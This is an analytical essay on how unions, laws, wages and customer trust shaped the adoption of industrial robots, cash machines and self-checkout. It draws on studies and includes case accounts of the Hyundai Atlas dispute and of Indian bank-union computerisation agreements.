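A national index gives the same score to a car plant with a powerful works council and a small workshop without one. Belloc, Burdin and Landini avoided this problem in *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020) by using the European Company Survey, which covers more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 countries. Workplaces with a works council or similar body were more likely to use robots, and more likely to use AI to analyse data, than comparable workplaces without one.

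Large, modern plants might be more likely to have both robots and employee representation. To reduce this concern, Belloc, Burdin and Landini used the fact that national laws give employees a right to representation only in workplaces above a certain size, which differs by country. Presidente objects that most of their evidence comes from a single point in time, and that the data following firms over time come only from Italy.

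The result could support the holdup argument, but the link between representation and robots is stronger where workers and managers cooperate, which suggests another explanation. If firms were buying robots to escape their workers' demands, they should do so most where relations are bad. Traverso and colleagues report that Belloc, Burdin and Landini think representatives favour machines that complement workers and make jobs more skilled. Presidente's model instead implies that strong labour institutions discourage such machines. This disagreement matters for generative AI, which can either help employees or replace them.

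### Do wages explain the ranking?

If unions and job protection affect robot adoption mainly by making labour more expensive, countries with high wages should have the most robots. Robots cost much the same everywhere, as *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022) points out, so a firm's savings from buying one depend largely on local labour costs.

In *Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?* (2018), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, estimated how many robots each country would have if adoption depended only on how quickly savings on factory wages cover a robot's cost. South Korea had 2.4 times as many as expected, and Singapore, Thailand, China and Taiwan were also well above the prediction. The US had about half as many as expected.

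China's high rank is probably due partly to the count of factory employees that the International Federation of Robotics has since corrected. Even without China, the leaders are not countries where unions set most people's pay. High wages give firms a reason to automate, but industrial policy, the mix of industries and the supply of engineers must explain much of why East Asian firms respond so strongly to them.

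### Germany: keeping the job, changing the task

German law gives employees a say in how a firm introduces robots but no general power to block them. Staff in any private workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council. The employer must inform the council about planned equipment and discuss with the council how it will affect employees' work. In firms with more than 20 employees, the council can also demand a "social plan" if a major change is likely to harm the staff. The plan may include compensation, retraining or transfers, and a conciliation board can impose one if the employer and the council cannot agree.

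Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and Woessner studied how robots affected German workers in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), using administrative records that follow individuals. Areas whose industries adopted more robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained enough service jobs to make up for the loss. Workers already employed in the affected industries became more likely to stay with their employer, often moving to a different and generally better job in the same plant.

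In Germany, robots mainly hurt young people who had not yet started factory work. Manufacturers reduced employment by hiring fewer new workers, and young people responded by choosing university over vocational training. In the US, robots mainly hurt workers in mid-career.

Unions probably contributed to this. Presidente notes that Dauth and colleagues found less displacement in German areas with higher union membership. He considers this hard to reconcile with his holdup argument and suggests that Germany may be a special case. But the two findings concern different outcomes. Strong unions could lead firms to buy more robots and also prevent them from dismissing the workers whose tasks the robots take over. The findings would conflict only if robots were useless to firms that keep their staff, and a growing exporter can use both the robots and the workers.

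The German evidence also has limits. Areas with many union members have different industries and employers from other areas, and works councils and unions are often present in the same plants, so their effects are hard to separate. Germany also gives employees seats on company boards. Presidente cites work by Jäger and colleagues that found these seats had only a limited effect on investment.

### South Korea: many robots and frequent strikes

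South Korea has the most robots and also some of the most combative unions in the rich world. This is possible partly because the robots and the unions are not always in the same factories. In 2013, according to Presidente's figures, South Korean car makers had roughly 100 robots per thousand employees, about the same as those in Belgium, France and Japan. The country stood out in electronics, with almost 80 robots per thousand employees. Japan had a similar number, but other OECD countries had 15 or fewer. Samsung, South Korea's largest electronics maker, had a policy of keeping unions out until 2020. Much of the country's lead therefore came from an industry where unions had no power to object.

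In the car industry, unions are strong and usually bargain with a single company. Strikes are frequent and expensive, which gives managers the motive to automate that the holdup argument describes. The unions have mostly fought over pay and job security. Workers with secure jobs can accept more robots as long as the company shrinks its workforce by not replacing people who retire. The car industry is consistent with the holdup argument, but it does not explain why South Korea has more robots than any other country.

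#### The Hyundai dispute over humanoid robots

Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Hyundai's subsidiary Boston Dynamics, has strained this arrangement. Hyundai presented its plans for Atlas at a Las Vegas trade show in January 2026. Later that month, its union said it would not accept a single Atlas on the production line without an agreement between labour and management, as Kim (2026) reported in *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동…“노사 합의 없인 1대도 안돼”*. By June, the union was ready to threaten a strike to win job guarantees, according to Lee (2026) in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*.

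Hyundai's union began partial strikes in July and held its first full-day strike in ten years in August. By the end of the dispute, each member had been on strike for 60 hours. Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) cites industry estimates of 55,200 lost vehicles and at least 2.3 trillion won in lost sales. Hyundai's own estimate was more than 1 trillion won, or about $720 million.

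Sources disagree about how much the strikes were about robots. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) describes new technology as one of the key issues that held up an agreement. Herald Economy's list of disagreements includes pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, but not robots. Hyundai said in July that the union's demands concerned pay and conditions and that the first Atlas robots would go to its American plant in 2028, according to *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Pay was probably the main cause, with robots adding to the distrust.

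Hyundai and its union reached a deal on 25 August, and union members approved it six days later with 61.55% of the vote. Most of the gains were financial, and the union valued the package at around 40 million won per member. Both sides accepted that the company needs robotics and AI-controlled machines to compete, as Hong (2026) reported in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*. Hyundai promised to keep the union informed about new technologies and to work with its employees in responding to changes in the industry.

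Hyundai also agreed to hire 500 technical workers for its domestic factories, 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. This is equal to a little over 1% of the union's almost 40,000 members. The reported terms do not include the veto over Atlas that the union had demanded in January. Kia, Hyundai's sister company, reached a tentative deal the same day without a strike, along with a separate agreement to protect jobs by making the company more competitive.

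Since then Hyundai has gone ahead outside South Korea, opening a centre in Georgia in September to train Atlas for factory work. It plans to use about 25,000 of the robots in Hyundai and Kia factories worldwide over the next few years (Lee 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). In November Boston Dynamics and the chip maker GlobalFoundries announced that they would test Atlas in chip manufacturing from 2027 (Kwon 2026, *현대차 아틀라스, 반도체 공장 간다···로봇 사업 외연 확장*). The union's strength in South Korea may be one reason Atlas is starting in the US, although a new plant is also an easier place to try a new machine.

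#### The law on strikes over management decisions

South Korean unions gained broader legal grounds to strike in March 2026, when an amendment known as the Yellow Envelope Law took effect. Strikes had been lawful only in disputes over working conditions such as pay and hours, and courts generally treated investment and restructuring as matters for management. The amendment, which parliament passed in August 2025, extended the definition of a labour dispute to management decisions that affect working conditions. It also limited the damages companies can claim from unions and strikers.

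A plan to replace workers with Atlas in Ulsan, Hyundai's main production site, would probably count as such a decision. It is less clear whether Korean workers could lawfully strike over robots in Georgia, since they would have to show that the American investment affects their own conditions. The 2026 strikes did not settle the question, because a strike over pay was already lawful under the old rules. Hyundai dropped ten claims against the union for damages and seizure of assets as part of the August deal.

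### The number of robots and who pays for them

Of the institutions that may have increased the number of robots, collective agreements and employee representation have the best evidence behind them. That evidence comes from both national and workplace data, and is strongest for industries with expensive, specialised equipment. The reason for the effect is less clear. Presidente's comparison of industries suggests that firms use robots to escape their workers' bargaining power, while the European workplace survey suggests that representatives help to make robots acceptable. Both explanations may be true, but in different plants.

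It is not known whether stricter dismissal law raises or lowers the number of robots in a country. Acemoglu and Restrepo's positive result comes from more countries, but Traverso and colleagues measured the law in more detail and gave reasons why it should deter investment. Dismissal rules alone therefore don't justify raising or lowering a forecast of a country's robot numbers.

There is better evidence that institutions determine whom robots harm. German unions and works councils did not keep robots out, but they seem to have shifted the harm from existing workers to young people looking for their first job. Hyundai's union won money, information and a few new jobs, while the company kept its plans for the Atlas robot. Car makers in France and Japan had about as many robots per employee as each other in 2013, although collective agreements covered almost all French workers and fewer than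 a fifth of Japanese ones.

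## Cash machines

Unlike a factory robot, a cash machine takes over part of a bank clerk's job in front of the customer, so its spread depends on customers as well as on employers and unions. Cash machines are also easier to compare across countries, because several rich countries started almost together. Barclays opened its first machine in London in June 1967, and a savings bank opened one in Uppsala nine days later (Thodenius, Bátiz-Lazo and Karlsson, *The history of the Swedish ATM*, 2010). The first American machine followed in September 1969, according to Silicon UK's *Tales In Tech History*, and Japanese banks started at about the same time. The adoption lag was nearly the same in all four countries, but they later differed widely in how much they used the machines. India, where bank unions limited computerisation, did not get its first machine until 1987.

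### Wage accounts and Saturday closing

In the 1960s, many European employers began paying wages into bank accounts instead of in cash. Workers then had to collect their cash from a branch, often at Friday lunchtime, and *The Origins of the Cashless Society* (Bátiz-Lazo, Karlsson and Thodenius, 2014) describes the long queues that resulted. The number of wage accounts at Swedish savings banks rose from 143,000 in 1962 to 870,000 in 1970. The banks won many of these accounts through their links with trade unions, whose officials often sat on the banks' boards.

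The new customers were expensive to serve. Between 1962 and 1967, the savings banks' staff grew from about 3,500 to 6,400, and administration costs at the 80 largest rose from 0.85% to 1.19% of deposits. The banks wanted machines to reduce their cashiers' workload and pay out cash when branches were closed, especially on Saturdays.

John Shepherd-Barron, who ran the banknote printer De La Rue, thought of a cash machine after his bank closed one Saturday morning before he could cash a cheque, according to Barclays' *From the archives the ATM is 50* (2017). The British bank employees' union was campaigning for a five-day week, and English banks stopped opening on Saturdays altogether in 1969.

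Bank unions helped create demand for cash machines by shortening opening hours. Unions may also have encouraged the use of robots, but through high wages or the threat of strikes. A machine that pays out cash on a Saturday is useful even if it replaces nobody, because no clerk would have been at work.

Banks closing on Saturdays helps explain why Britain and Sweden started using cash machines early, but not how many machines they later installed. In 1972, a group of Swedish commercial banks, the post office and rural credit societies opened a joint network called Bankomat, which they hoped would serve 1.8 million wage accounts. By January 1974 they had issued only 29,443 cards.

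Security was one problem in the early years. A thief worked out how card numbers were linked to secret codes and spent an Easter holiday travelling around Sweden withdrawing money from the machines. After further problems in 1971, the savings banks considered closing all of theirs.

### Savings banks and shared networks

Most early machines had no connection to the bank's records, so they could not check a customer's balance. A commercial bank could treat an excessive withdrawal as an overdraft, but regulations restricted overdrafts at savings banks, so savings banks needed machines that checked and updated the account during the withdrawal. *Building Bankomat* (Bátiz-Lazo, Karlsson and Thodenius, 2010) argues that this need led British and Swedish savings banks to develop computer networks and cash machines together.

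Few savings banks could afford such a network alone. Sweden's savings banks jointly owned a data-processing company, which had linked 15 of them in a national network by 1974. In 1977 the banks installed the first of 600 American-made cash machines, all connected to the banks' computers from the start. In 1984 they agreed to buy machines from the Japanese company Omron, which eventually supplied 900. Their network, Minuten, competed with Bankomat until the two networks agreed to accept each other's cards.

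When banks share cash machines, every card becomes more useful without anyone buying another machine. If five banks with 200 machines each share them, each bank's customers can use 1,000 instead of 200. But each bank then has less reason to install more, because its rivals' customers will benefit too. A country with fully shared machines may therefore need fewer of them to provide the same service. Batiz-Lazo's *Emergence and evolution of ATM networks in the UK, 1967-2000* (2009) describes how British banks moved from separate networks to a single shared one over that period.

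Cooperation was harder in the United States. Maixé-Altés (2015), in *Divergent Paths to a Network World*, contrasts the strong national associations of European savings banks with the fragmented American industry. In 1987, savings banks and similar mutual institutions had 40.5% of the market in Sweden and 39.1% in Spain, so a decision by their association could affect a large part of the banking system.

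### American limits on branches

For much of the twentieth century, American banks generally could not open branches in other states, and some states allowed a bank only one office. A cash machine could serve customers where the bank could not open a branch, but in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that a machine away from a bank's premises counted as a branch, so the same limits could apply to it. State laws also differed on whether banks could install machines off their premises and whether they had to share them with other banks.

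Sharma's *Behind the Diffusion Curve* uses these differences to study when American banks bought their first cash machine. It estimates the hazard rate, the chance that a bank adopts in a given period if it has not already done so. Banks were more likely to adopt in states that restricted or banned branches but allowed machines away from bank premises. This suggests that banks used machines as a substitute for branches where the law let them.

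Large banks, banks with fast-growing deposits, banks in cities and banks in high-wage areas also adopted earlier. The wage result fits the theory that expensive labour encourages automation. However, wages tend to be higher in large cities, where a machine also has more customers, and statistical adjustment may not fully separate the effect of wages from the effect of having more customers. Laws that forced banks to share their machines had a negative but statistically insignificant effect on adoption.

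Cash machines later spread well beyond banks. Many countries let independent companies operate them, and these companies put them in corner shops, petrol stations and casinos, according to IOL's *The ATM is 50 years old*. In the US, the main card networks began allowing machine owners to charge users a fee in 1996, which made it profitable to install machines in places with few customers. The high number of machines in the US is therefore partly a result of rules on fees and ownership, and is weak evidence about bank workers or their unions.

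### Who adopted first in Britain

Gourlay and Pentecost (2000), in *The Determinants of Technology Diffusion*, studied 12 British retail banks and 86 building societies, which are mutual lenders that also take savings, from 1972 to 1997. They excluded the machines of 1967, which did not charge the customer's account directly. In simplified form, their model of the hazard rate is

h(t) = h0(t) × e^(b1x1 + b2x2 + …)

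Here h0(t) is the rate in year t that all institutions share, the x's are characteristics such as size and profit, and the b's are their estimated effects. If a characteristic has a b of 0.7, an institution with it is about twice as likely to adopt in any year as one without it, because e^0.7 is about 2.

Large, profitable institutions with growing deposits adopted sooner. So did those that had used the earlier cash dispensers, which suggests that experience with one generation of a technology helps with the next. The rate at which institutions without a machine adopted one peaked in 1985. No institution in the sample bought its first machine after 1989, although at least 35 still had none in 1997.

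Gourlay and Pentecost found little evidence that the chance to save labour mattered. They measured it by the number of staff per branch, which had no significant effect in the main models, though it was just significant at the 5% level in two of the six versions they report. They acknowledge that this may be a poor measure, since staff numbers also reflect the services a branch offers. They also cite work by Ingham and Thompson in which building societies with higher labour costs were more likely to adopt. The British evidence is therefore too mixed to show that labour costs were unimportant.

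The American and British studies both concern a bank's first machine, so they cannot explain why one country ended up with several times as many machines as another. Each study also covers a single country, where national conditions such as cash habits are roughly the same for every bank, so comparing those banks cannot show how such conditions affect adoption.

### Learning from other users

Antonides, Amesz and Hulscher (1999), in *Adoption of payment systems in ten countries*, compared countries directly. They fitted adoption curves to four payment systems, including cash machines and bankers' cards, between 1988 and 1996. Models of this kind usually divide the causes of adoption into external influences, such as advertising, and internal ones, such as seeing other people use the product. If p is the share of potential users who have already adopted, the share who adopt in the next period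 is

(a + b × p) × (1 − p)

In the model, a is the external influence and b is the internal influence, which grows as more people use the system. Without external influence, the model gives the logistic curve. Antonides and his co-authors concluded that adoption came almost entirely from internal influence, which they interpret as social learning. They also found that use of an earlier payment system affected adoption of the next one.

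In 1961, a New York bank installed a machine that took deposits in envelopes, but removed it after six months because customers did not accept it. American banks later tried again, partly because of the Swedish and British machines.

The shape of an adoption curve cannot show that people learned from each other. Cash cards also became more useful as banks added and shared machines, and the machines became cheaper. Both changes would speed up adoption as the number of users grew, just as learning would. The data also begin 21 years after the first machines, too late to show what persuaded the earliest users. Sharma found that banks were more likely to adopt the machines when more of their local competitors had done so, but this could be because they copied their rivals or because they feared losing customers to them.

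### Cash in Japan

Japan had many of the conditions that favour cash machines. Employers began paying wages into bank accounts, but individuals rarely wrote cheques and shops relied heavily on cash, so people had to withdraw most of what they spent. Low crime made it safer to carry large sums. Cash machines in Britain had mainly served customers when branches were shut, but for a long time many in Japan closed in the evening and at weekends. Seven Bank, founded in 2001, then put machines in 7-Eleven convenience stores, where customers could use them at almost any hour.

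Japan's attachment to cash favoured cash machines but slowed the switch to cashless payment. Cards and other cashless methods accounted for only about 13% of consumer spending in 2010, though more than 40% by 2024, according to Japanese government figures. The same norm can therefore have opposite effects on two technologies in one industry, so a general label such as "open to technology" is a poor guide to how quickly Japan, or any other country, will adopt a new technology.

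### India's agreements with bank unions

India is the clearest case of unions slowing the adoption of the technology behind cash machines. In September 1983, 58 banks signed an agreement on computerisation with three unions, a minister told parliament (Parliament of India, *Written Answers*, 1984). Very few banks had their own computer at the time.

The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Computerisation in Banks* (1989) sets out the terms on which banks could use accounting machines and computers. Banks could use accounting machines only for listed tasks, such as keeping savings accounts and preparing payrolls, and generally could not use them in rural branches. Each bank could have no more than one large computer in any town or city. Banks could not dismiss anyone because of the machines, and had to find displaced employees other work in the same city or town.

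In 1984 a committee of the Reserve Bank, India's central bank, recommended 30,000 machines for 8,500 branches by 1989. But the banks and unions disagreed over what their 1983 agreement allowed, and in March 1987 they signed a new one with much stricter limits than the committee's plan.

| | Terms of the 1987 agreement |
|---|---|
| Number of machines | Up to 3,500 by September 1987 and 5,700 over the following two years |
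| Memory | No more than 256 kilobytes |
| Use | One type of work per machine, with no connection to other machines |
| Location | Only busy branches, and none in rural or semi-urban areas |
| Pay | An extra 350 rupees a month for operators |

These limits were not absolute, because a bank could negotiate wider use with its own union. But they affected a basic requirement of a cash machine network. A customer can withdraw money safely at another branch only if the machine there can check the account, and the agreement required branch machines to work offline.

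#### What the unions delayed

The unions more clearly delayed the computerisation of branches than the purchase of cash machines. By September 1989, banks had installed 4,776 of the 5,700 permitted machines, and only 3,409 were in regular use. The banks had trouble with power cuts, cramped branches and software, so they would probably have missed the original target of 30,000 machines even without the unions.

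Cash machines had further disadvantages. In 1989 each cost between 1.5 and 2 million rupees, most of it in scarce foreign currency. That would pay a clerk's wages for at least 40 years, assuming 3,000 rupees a month. The Reserve Bank's committee also mentioned worn banknotes, which the machines might not count correctly, and the high minimum balances that banks required of cardholders. It did not list union opposition as a disadvantage. The committee recommended starting with a shared network in Bombay, and considered a plan for 24 machines serving 126,000 cardholders.

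A foreign bank installed India's first cash machine in December 1987. The bank was Citibank according to the trade site ATM Marketplace, and HSBC according to other accounts. India's first shared network opened in 1998, nine years after a committee recommended one.

Comparing India with Pakistan, where the Indian agreements did not apply, gives a rough idea of how much those agreements mattered. Pakistan had 206 cash machines at the end of 2000 and 399 at the end of 2002, according to State Bank of Pakistan's *Statistics on Electronic Banking (2000-2002)*. India had about seven times as many people, and three of its banks alone had about 4,500 machines in October 2003, so it did not clearly have fewer machines per person than Pakistan. Poverty and the cost of imported equipment probably kept numbers low in both countries, though Indian unions may have added to the delay in India.

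#### What ended the delay

Union opposition continued into the 1990s. In a leaflet for a strike in March 1993, the All India Reserve Bank Workers' Organisation (1993) demanded an end to "indiscreet computerisation", along with better pensions and an end to a ban on recruitment. Another obstacle was that the communications network 30 banks had joined was not yet stable, according to a speech published by the Reserve Bank of India (1993). Later in 1993 the banks and unions signed a new agreement that allowed much wider use of computers and networks.

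The government also began to license new private banks, which had no old systems or working practices to change. The Reserve Bank of India's *Other Related Issues* notes that these banks started with the latest technology. By 1997, competition over customer service was pushing state-owned banks to modernise, Business Standard reported.

In November 1998, the Indian government's anti-corruption commission ordered banks to computerise 70% of their business before January 2001, according to the Reserve Bank of India (1999). The commission wanted to oversee the banks better, but computerised branches also made it easier to connect cash machines.

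The number of machines then grew quickly. State Bank of India, the largest state-owned bank, had about 100 networked machines in 2001 (ATM Marketplace, 2002). By October 2003, it and its associated banks had 2,068 (domain-b, *SBI ties up for ATM network with ICICI Bank, HDFC Bank*, 2003). ICICI Bank, one of the new private banks, had 1,725 despite having far fewer branches. India as a whole had about 27,000 machines by 2007 and more than 200,000 by 2017.

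The order of events suggests that the 1993 agreement allowed faster growth and that competition gave banks a reason to pursue it. The agreement alone was not enough, because most of the growth came at least five years later. In 1998 a committee on banking reform reviewed the slow progress. The extracts published by the Reserve Bank of India list seven causes, including poor telecommunications and uncertain law. Unions are not on the list, but the first cause, inadequate bank automation, resulted partly from the union agreements.

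Forecasters can usefully distinguish between resistance that delays adoption and resistance that lowers its eventual level. Indian unions could restrict what existing banks did, but the restrictions hurt those banks once new competitors could take their customers. A similar union might keep restrictions in place longer in an industry that new firms cannot easily enter.

### What happened to bank tellers

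The best-known study of how cash machines affected jobs is *Toil and Technology* (2015), by the economist James Bessen, which describes the American case. The US had about 100,000 cash machines in 1995 and 400,000 in 2010, yet it had slightly more bank tellers in 2010 than in 1980. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas.

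These figures imply that the two effects nearly cancelled out. For every 100 branches at the start, there were

- 100 × 20 = 2,000 tellers in 1988
- 143 × 13 ≈ 1,860 tellers in 2004

The number of tellers fell by about 7%, but would have fallen by 35% if the number of branches had stayed the same. The remaining tellers also spent more of their time selling services and less counting cash.

Banks also opened new branches because American states relaxed their limits on branches during the same period, and from 1994 federal law made it easier to expand across state lines. Without this deregulation, many more tellers might have lost their jobs to the machines. Bessen's result is therefore weak evidence that automation will preserve jobs in countries or industries without similar room to expand.

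The number of US bank tellers later fell from about 560,000 in 2010 to around 350,000 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Banks closed branches as customers moved to banking by phone and computer, which can replace the whole visit to a branch, including the teller's part in it. Anyone who judged automation's effect on tellers in 2010 would have missed most of the fall.

### Why there was little backlash

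The slow fall in jobs probably helped to keep protest mild in rich countries. At British savings banks, employment even rose as cash machines spread, from about 17,000 people in 1980 to 43,600 in 1989. Gourlay and Pentecost cite evidence that British banks moved counter staff to other work. When unions bargained over the machines, the sums were sometimes small. In a case before Ireland's Labour Court, bank staff rejected an offer of £50 before tax for an allowance covering alarms and cash machines.

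Employment growth alone doesn't prevent opposition to cash machines. Indian banks had rapidly added branches and staff for two decades, and the 1983 agreement ruled out dismissals, but unions still restricted the machines because they expected job losses later and secure office work was hard to find. European bank workers could find other jobs more easily, and many gained free Saturdays at about the time the machines arrived.

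Early protest seems to depend more on expected job losses than on actual ones, which nobody can observe when a machine first appears. Teller jobs were slow to fall, which helps to explain why protest did not grow later. By the time these jobs fell sharply in the US, cash machines were decades old and customers relied on them.

### When a low count means that a country has moved on

The number of cash machines in a country once showed how far it had automated its banking, but digital payment has made that number harder to interpret. International Monetary Fund and industry figures suggest that in the early 2020s Japan had well over 100 machines per 100,000 adults, Sweden about 30 and India about 25. On this measure Sweden looks much like India, although Sweden was one of the first two countries to install cash machines and India started 20 years later.

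Sweden and India reached their low figures in different ways. Sweden had a little over 40 machines per 100,000 adults around 2010, then lost many as people switched to cards and the payment app Swish. India kept adding machines until the late 2010s. Growth has nearly stopped since then, as Indians took up phone payments before cash machines became as common there as in Britain or Japan.

Britain has moved away from cash less than Sweden has, but its cash machines fell from 70,000 in 2017, or about 130 per 100,000 adults, to fewer than 50,000 by 2024, or under 90 per 100,000. Ranking the three European and Asian pioneers by cash machines today would put Japan first, Britain second and Sweden last. Ranking them by how little their shoppers use cash would reverse the order.

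## Self-checkout

Self-checkout relies on customers to scan everything in their baskets, whereas a bank can leave customers alone with a cash machine because it checks the account before it pays out. Self-checkout saves the retailer money on cashiers' wages but increases the stock lost to theft and mistakes, so trust in customers might affect its adoption more than it affected the adoption of robots or cash machines.

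No sound cross-country regression exists for self-checkout because nobody publishes comparable counts for enough countries. The evidence consists of studies of losses, a few national counts, and disputes over particular shops and laws.

### The retailer's sum

A retailer's yearly gain from self-checkout is roughly

wages saved − supervision − equipment − extra losses

Suppose a supermarket with sales of €10 million a year replaces three staffed tills with six self-checkout machines and one attendant. It opens 72 hours a week, and 40% of its sales by value go through the machines. The table uses an assumed equipment cost and the 2025 minimum wages in Germany (€12.82 an hour) and South Africa (28.79 rand, or about €1.44). The extra losses follow a rule from *Self-Checkout in Retail*, a 2018 study by the criminologist Adrian Beck for the retail industry group ECR. For every 1% of sales that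 goes through the machines, a shop loses an extra 0.01% of its total sales.

| Thousands of euros a year | Germany | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved at three tills | 144 | 16 |
| Supervision by one attendant | −48 | −5 |
| Equipment and upkeep | −25 | −25 |
| Extra losses | −40 | −40 |
| Gain | 31 | −54 |

On these figures, the machines are worth buying once a cashier costs more than about €8.70 an hour, which is six times the South African minimum wage. The South African shop would lose money even if nobody stole anything, because the equipment costs more than the wages it saves. Many cashiers earn more than the minimum, and employers also pay social contributions, so the German gain is probably larger than €31,000. The losses in both columns may be too high because they are based on shelf prices rather than what the shop paid for the stock.

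Wages cannot be the whole explanation, though. Wages in Brazil and Mexico are far below Germany's, yet shipments of self-checkout terminals to both countries reached record levels in 2024, according to *Retailers Invest in Self-checkout Solutions Despite Shrinkage Concerns*, by the market research firm Datos Insights. Beck (2022), in *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail*, gives two reasons besides labour costs for the growth of self-checkout: shops want to remove delays that might drive customers to buy online, and the technology has become cheaper and more reliable.

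### How much shops lose

Beck has studied self-checkout losses for more than a decade. He and his colleague Matt Hopkins analysed nearly 12 million shopping trips at four British retailers between 2013 and 2015 and found much higher losses where customers scanned their own goods, according to ASIS International's *Crime of Opportunity*. For the 2018 study, Beck used video analysis of €72 billion of self-checkout sales and compared stock losses in thousands of stores. Canadian Grocer reported that a typical grocer was then losing about 0.67% of its sales. Under Beck's rule, putting a quarter of sales through the machines would add losses of another 0.25% of sales, raising the total by more than a third.

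Losses can be higher when customers scan goods as they walk around the shop. Beck put losses from these systems at 0.007% to 0.104% for each 1% of sales, compared with 0.01% for fixed machines.

In 2022 Beck surveyed 93 retailers in 25 countries. They attributed up to 23% of their unexplained store losses to self-checkout, and thought 48% of the self-checkout losses were deliberate. These figures are estimates, mostly by loss-prevention managers, and Beck warns that large Western retailers dominate the sample.

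Hopkins led a larger study, published in 2026, of 39 retailers with a combined turnover of €1 trillion. Store losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after stores introduced self-checkout, according to the University of Leicester. The Grocer reports that losses were 33% higher in stores with the machines than in stores without them. The 22% figure is better evidence of the machines' effect, because retailers may install them first in large, busy stores that would have higher losses anyway.

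The new result suggests that the 2018 rule may be too pessimistic. Hopkins found that 54% of transactions in equipped stores go through self-checkout. If 54% of sales did too, extra losses under the rule would be 0.54% of sales. Estimates of grocers' usual losses range from 0.67% to 1.5% of sales, so total losses should have risen by 36% to 81%. Part of the difference may be because people use the machines for small baskets, which would make their share of sales lower than their share of transactions. In the German example, a 22% rise would cost the shop between €15,000 and €33,000 a year instead of €40,000.

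Most incidents of loss at self-checkout are small. Customers miss a scan in 1% to 4.8% of transactions, and each missed scan costs the shop €2.50 on average. A customer who walks out without paying for anything costs it €88 on average, about 35 times as much. Retailers cannot reliably tell thieves from careless shoppers, and their estimates of the share of losses due to theft ranged from 6% to 80%.

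### Who has the machines

Datos Insights' *Global Self-Checkout Shipments Return to Historic Highs* counts about 217,000 deliveries of new terminals worldwide in 2023, nearly 205,000 in 2024 and nearly 220,000 in 2025, when demand grew most in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Payments Dive reports that the US is the largest market. Deliveries include replacements for old machines, so a country that installed self-checkout early can have high deliveries without increasing its total number of terminals.

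Germany has the best public data series on self-checkout. The EHI, a retail research institute in Cologne, surveys the market about every two years. Logan's *50 percent more self-checkouts in Germany since 2023* reports the EHI's counts, which are shown below with the growth they imply.

| Year | Machines in Germany | Average yearly growth since previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2,150 | |
| 2019 | 4,760 | 22% |
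| 2021 | 7,240 | 23% |
| 2023 | 16,000 | 49% |
| 2025 | 38,650 | 55% |

Britain is probably the best country to compare with Germany. In 2023 British news reports, citing the research firm RBR (now part of Datos Insights), put the number of self-checkout machines in the country's supermarkets at about 80,000. That is almost 120 per 100,000 people, compared with 19 in Germany that year. The German figure, from the EHI, includes machines in all kinds of shop, so the real gap was probably wider. By 2025 Germany had reached 46 per 100,000.

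A forecast based on German data from 2015 to 2021 would have badly underestimated how fast self-checkout spread afterwards. Even now, only one German till in 18 is a self-checkout, according to Euro Security's *Every 18th checkout is a self-service checkout* (2025).

### Wages and staff shortages

Frank Horst, who runs the EHI's work in this area, says staff shortages in particular have sped up the spread of self-checkout in Germany. Economists have tested statistically whether scarce labour speeds up the adoption of robots, but for self-checkout the argument rests on what retailers say.

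The timing also fits a wage explanation. Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, at €8.50 an hour, close to the break-even wage in the example. It rose from €9.82 to €12 during 2022, as the number of machines began to grow much faster. But Germans also used cards more after the pandemic, and large chains changed their plans. Lidl and Kaufland, which belong to the same German group, were leading buyers of terminals in 2025 and are installing them across Europe. When a few companies decide for many countries at once, national conditions explain less of the difference between those countries.

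### Trust and shoppers' habits

In a survey by The Grocer, almost 40% of British shoppers had failed to scan at least one item at self-checkout, and about a third admitted weighing loose goods incorrectly. Yet Britain adopted self-checkout early and used it heavily, so a country does not need especially honest shoppers to adopt it.

Retailers can partly replace trust with checks. Hopkins found that more than 80% of customers correct their mistake after an on-screen prompt to check or rescan an item. One retailer reduced walkouts by 28% with exit gates, and screens showing customers a video of themselves cut losses by 12%. Low trust therefore makes self-checkout more expensive but doesn't rule it out, and the cost should fall as cameras and software improve. No study seems to have compared self-checkout theft between high-trust and low-trust countries, so the size of the effect is unknown.

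Self-checkout is less useful where shoppers prefer cash or have no bank account, because many machines take only cards. Japanese supermarkets often have a cashier scan the goods and the customer pay at a machine. This saves less labour than full self-checkout, but it suits shoppers who expect personal service and makes missed scans unlikely.

Some people object to doing a cashier's work without pay. *The cost of convenience* (Ulrich, 2026) describes research by the business professor Mathieu Lajante on whether self-checkout creates value with customers or extracts it from them. A New York bill would have given customers a 10% discount for using the machines, but it was still in committee when the session ended, according to Post-Journal's *Lawmaker proposes self-checkout discount* (2026). Researchers at the Bundestag, the German parliament, looked for a German retailer that offered such a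 discount and found none. A 10% discount would be far more than shops save, since in the German example wages saved minus the cost of supervision are only 2.4% of self-checkout sales.

### Retailers that removed machines by choice

Dollar General, an American discount chain, removed self-checkout from about 12,000 stores in the first half of 2024, mainly to reduce losses. Booths, a supermarket chain in the north of England, announced in 2023 that it would remove the machines from all but two of its 28 stores after customers complained that they were slow and impersonal. Neither company was responding to a strike or a law. Their decisions show that the drawbacks of self-checkout can outweigh the savings even in a high-wage country. They had little effect on the wider market, since worldwide deliveries in 2025 were close to the record.

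### Sunday opening in France and Germany

French law forbids food shops to employ staff after 1 p.m. on Sundays, with some exceptions. They can still open with automatic tills, as a minister told the Assemblée nationale, unless the local prefect has ordered shops to close. Self-checkout is then useful without replacing anyone, like a cash machine on a Saturday. The retailer gains the profit on sales it would otherwise have missed.

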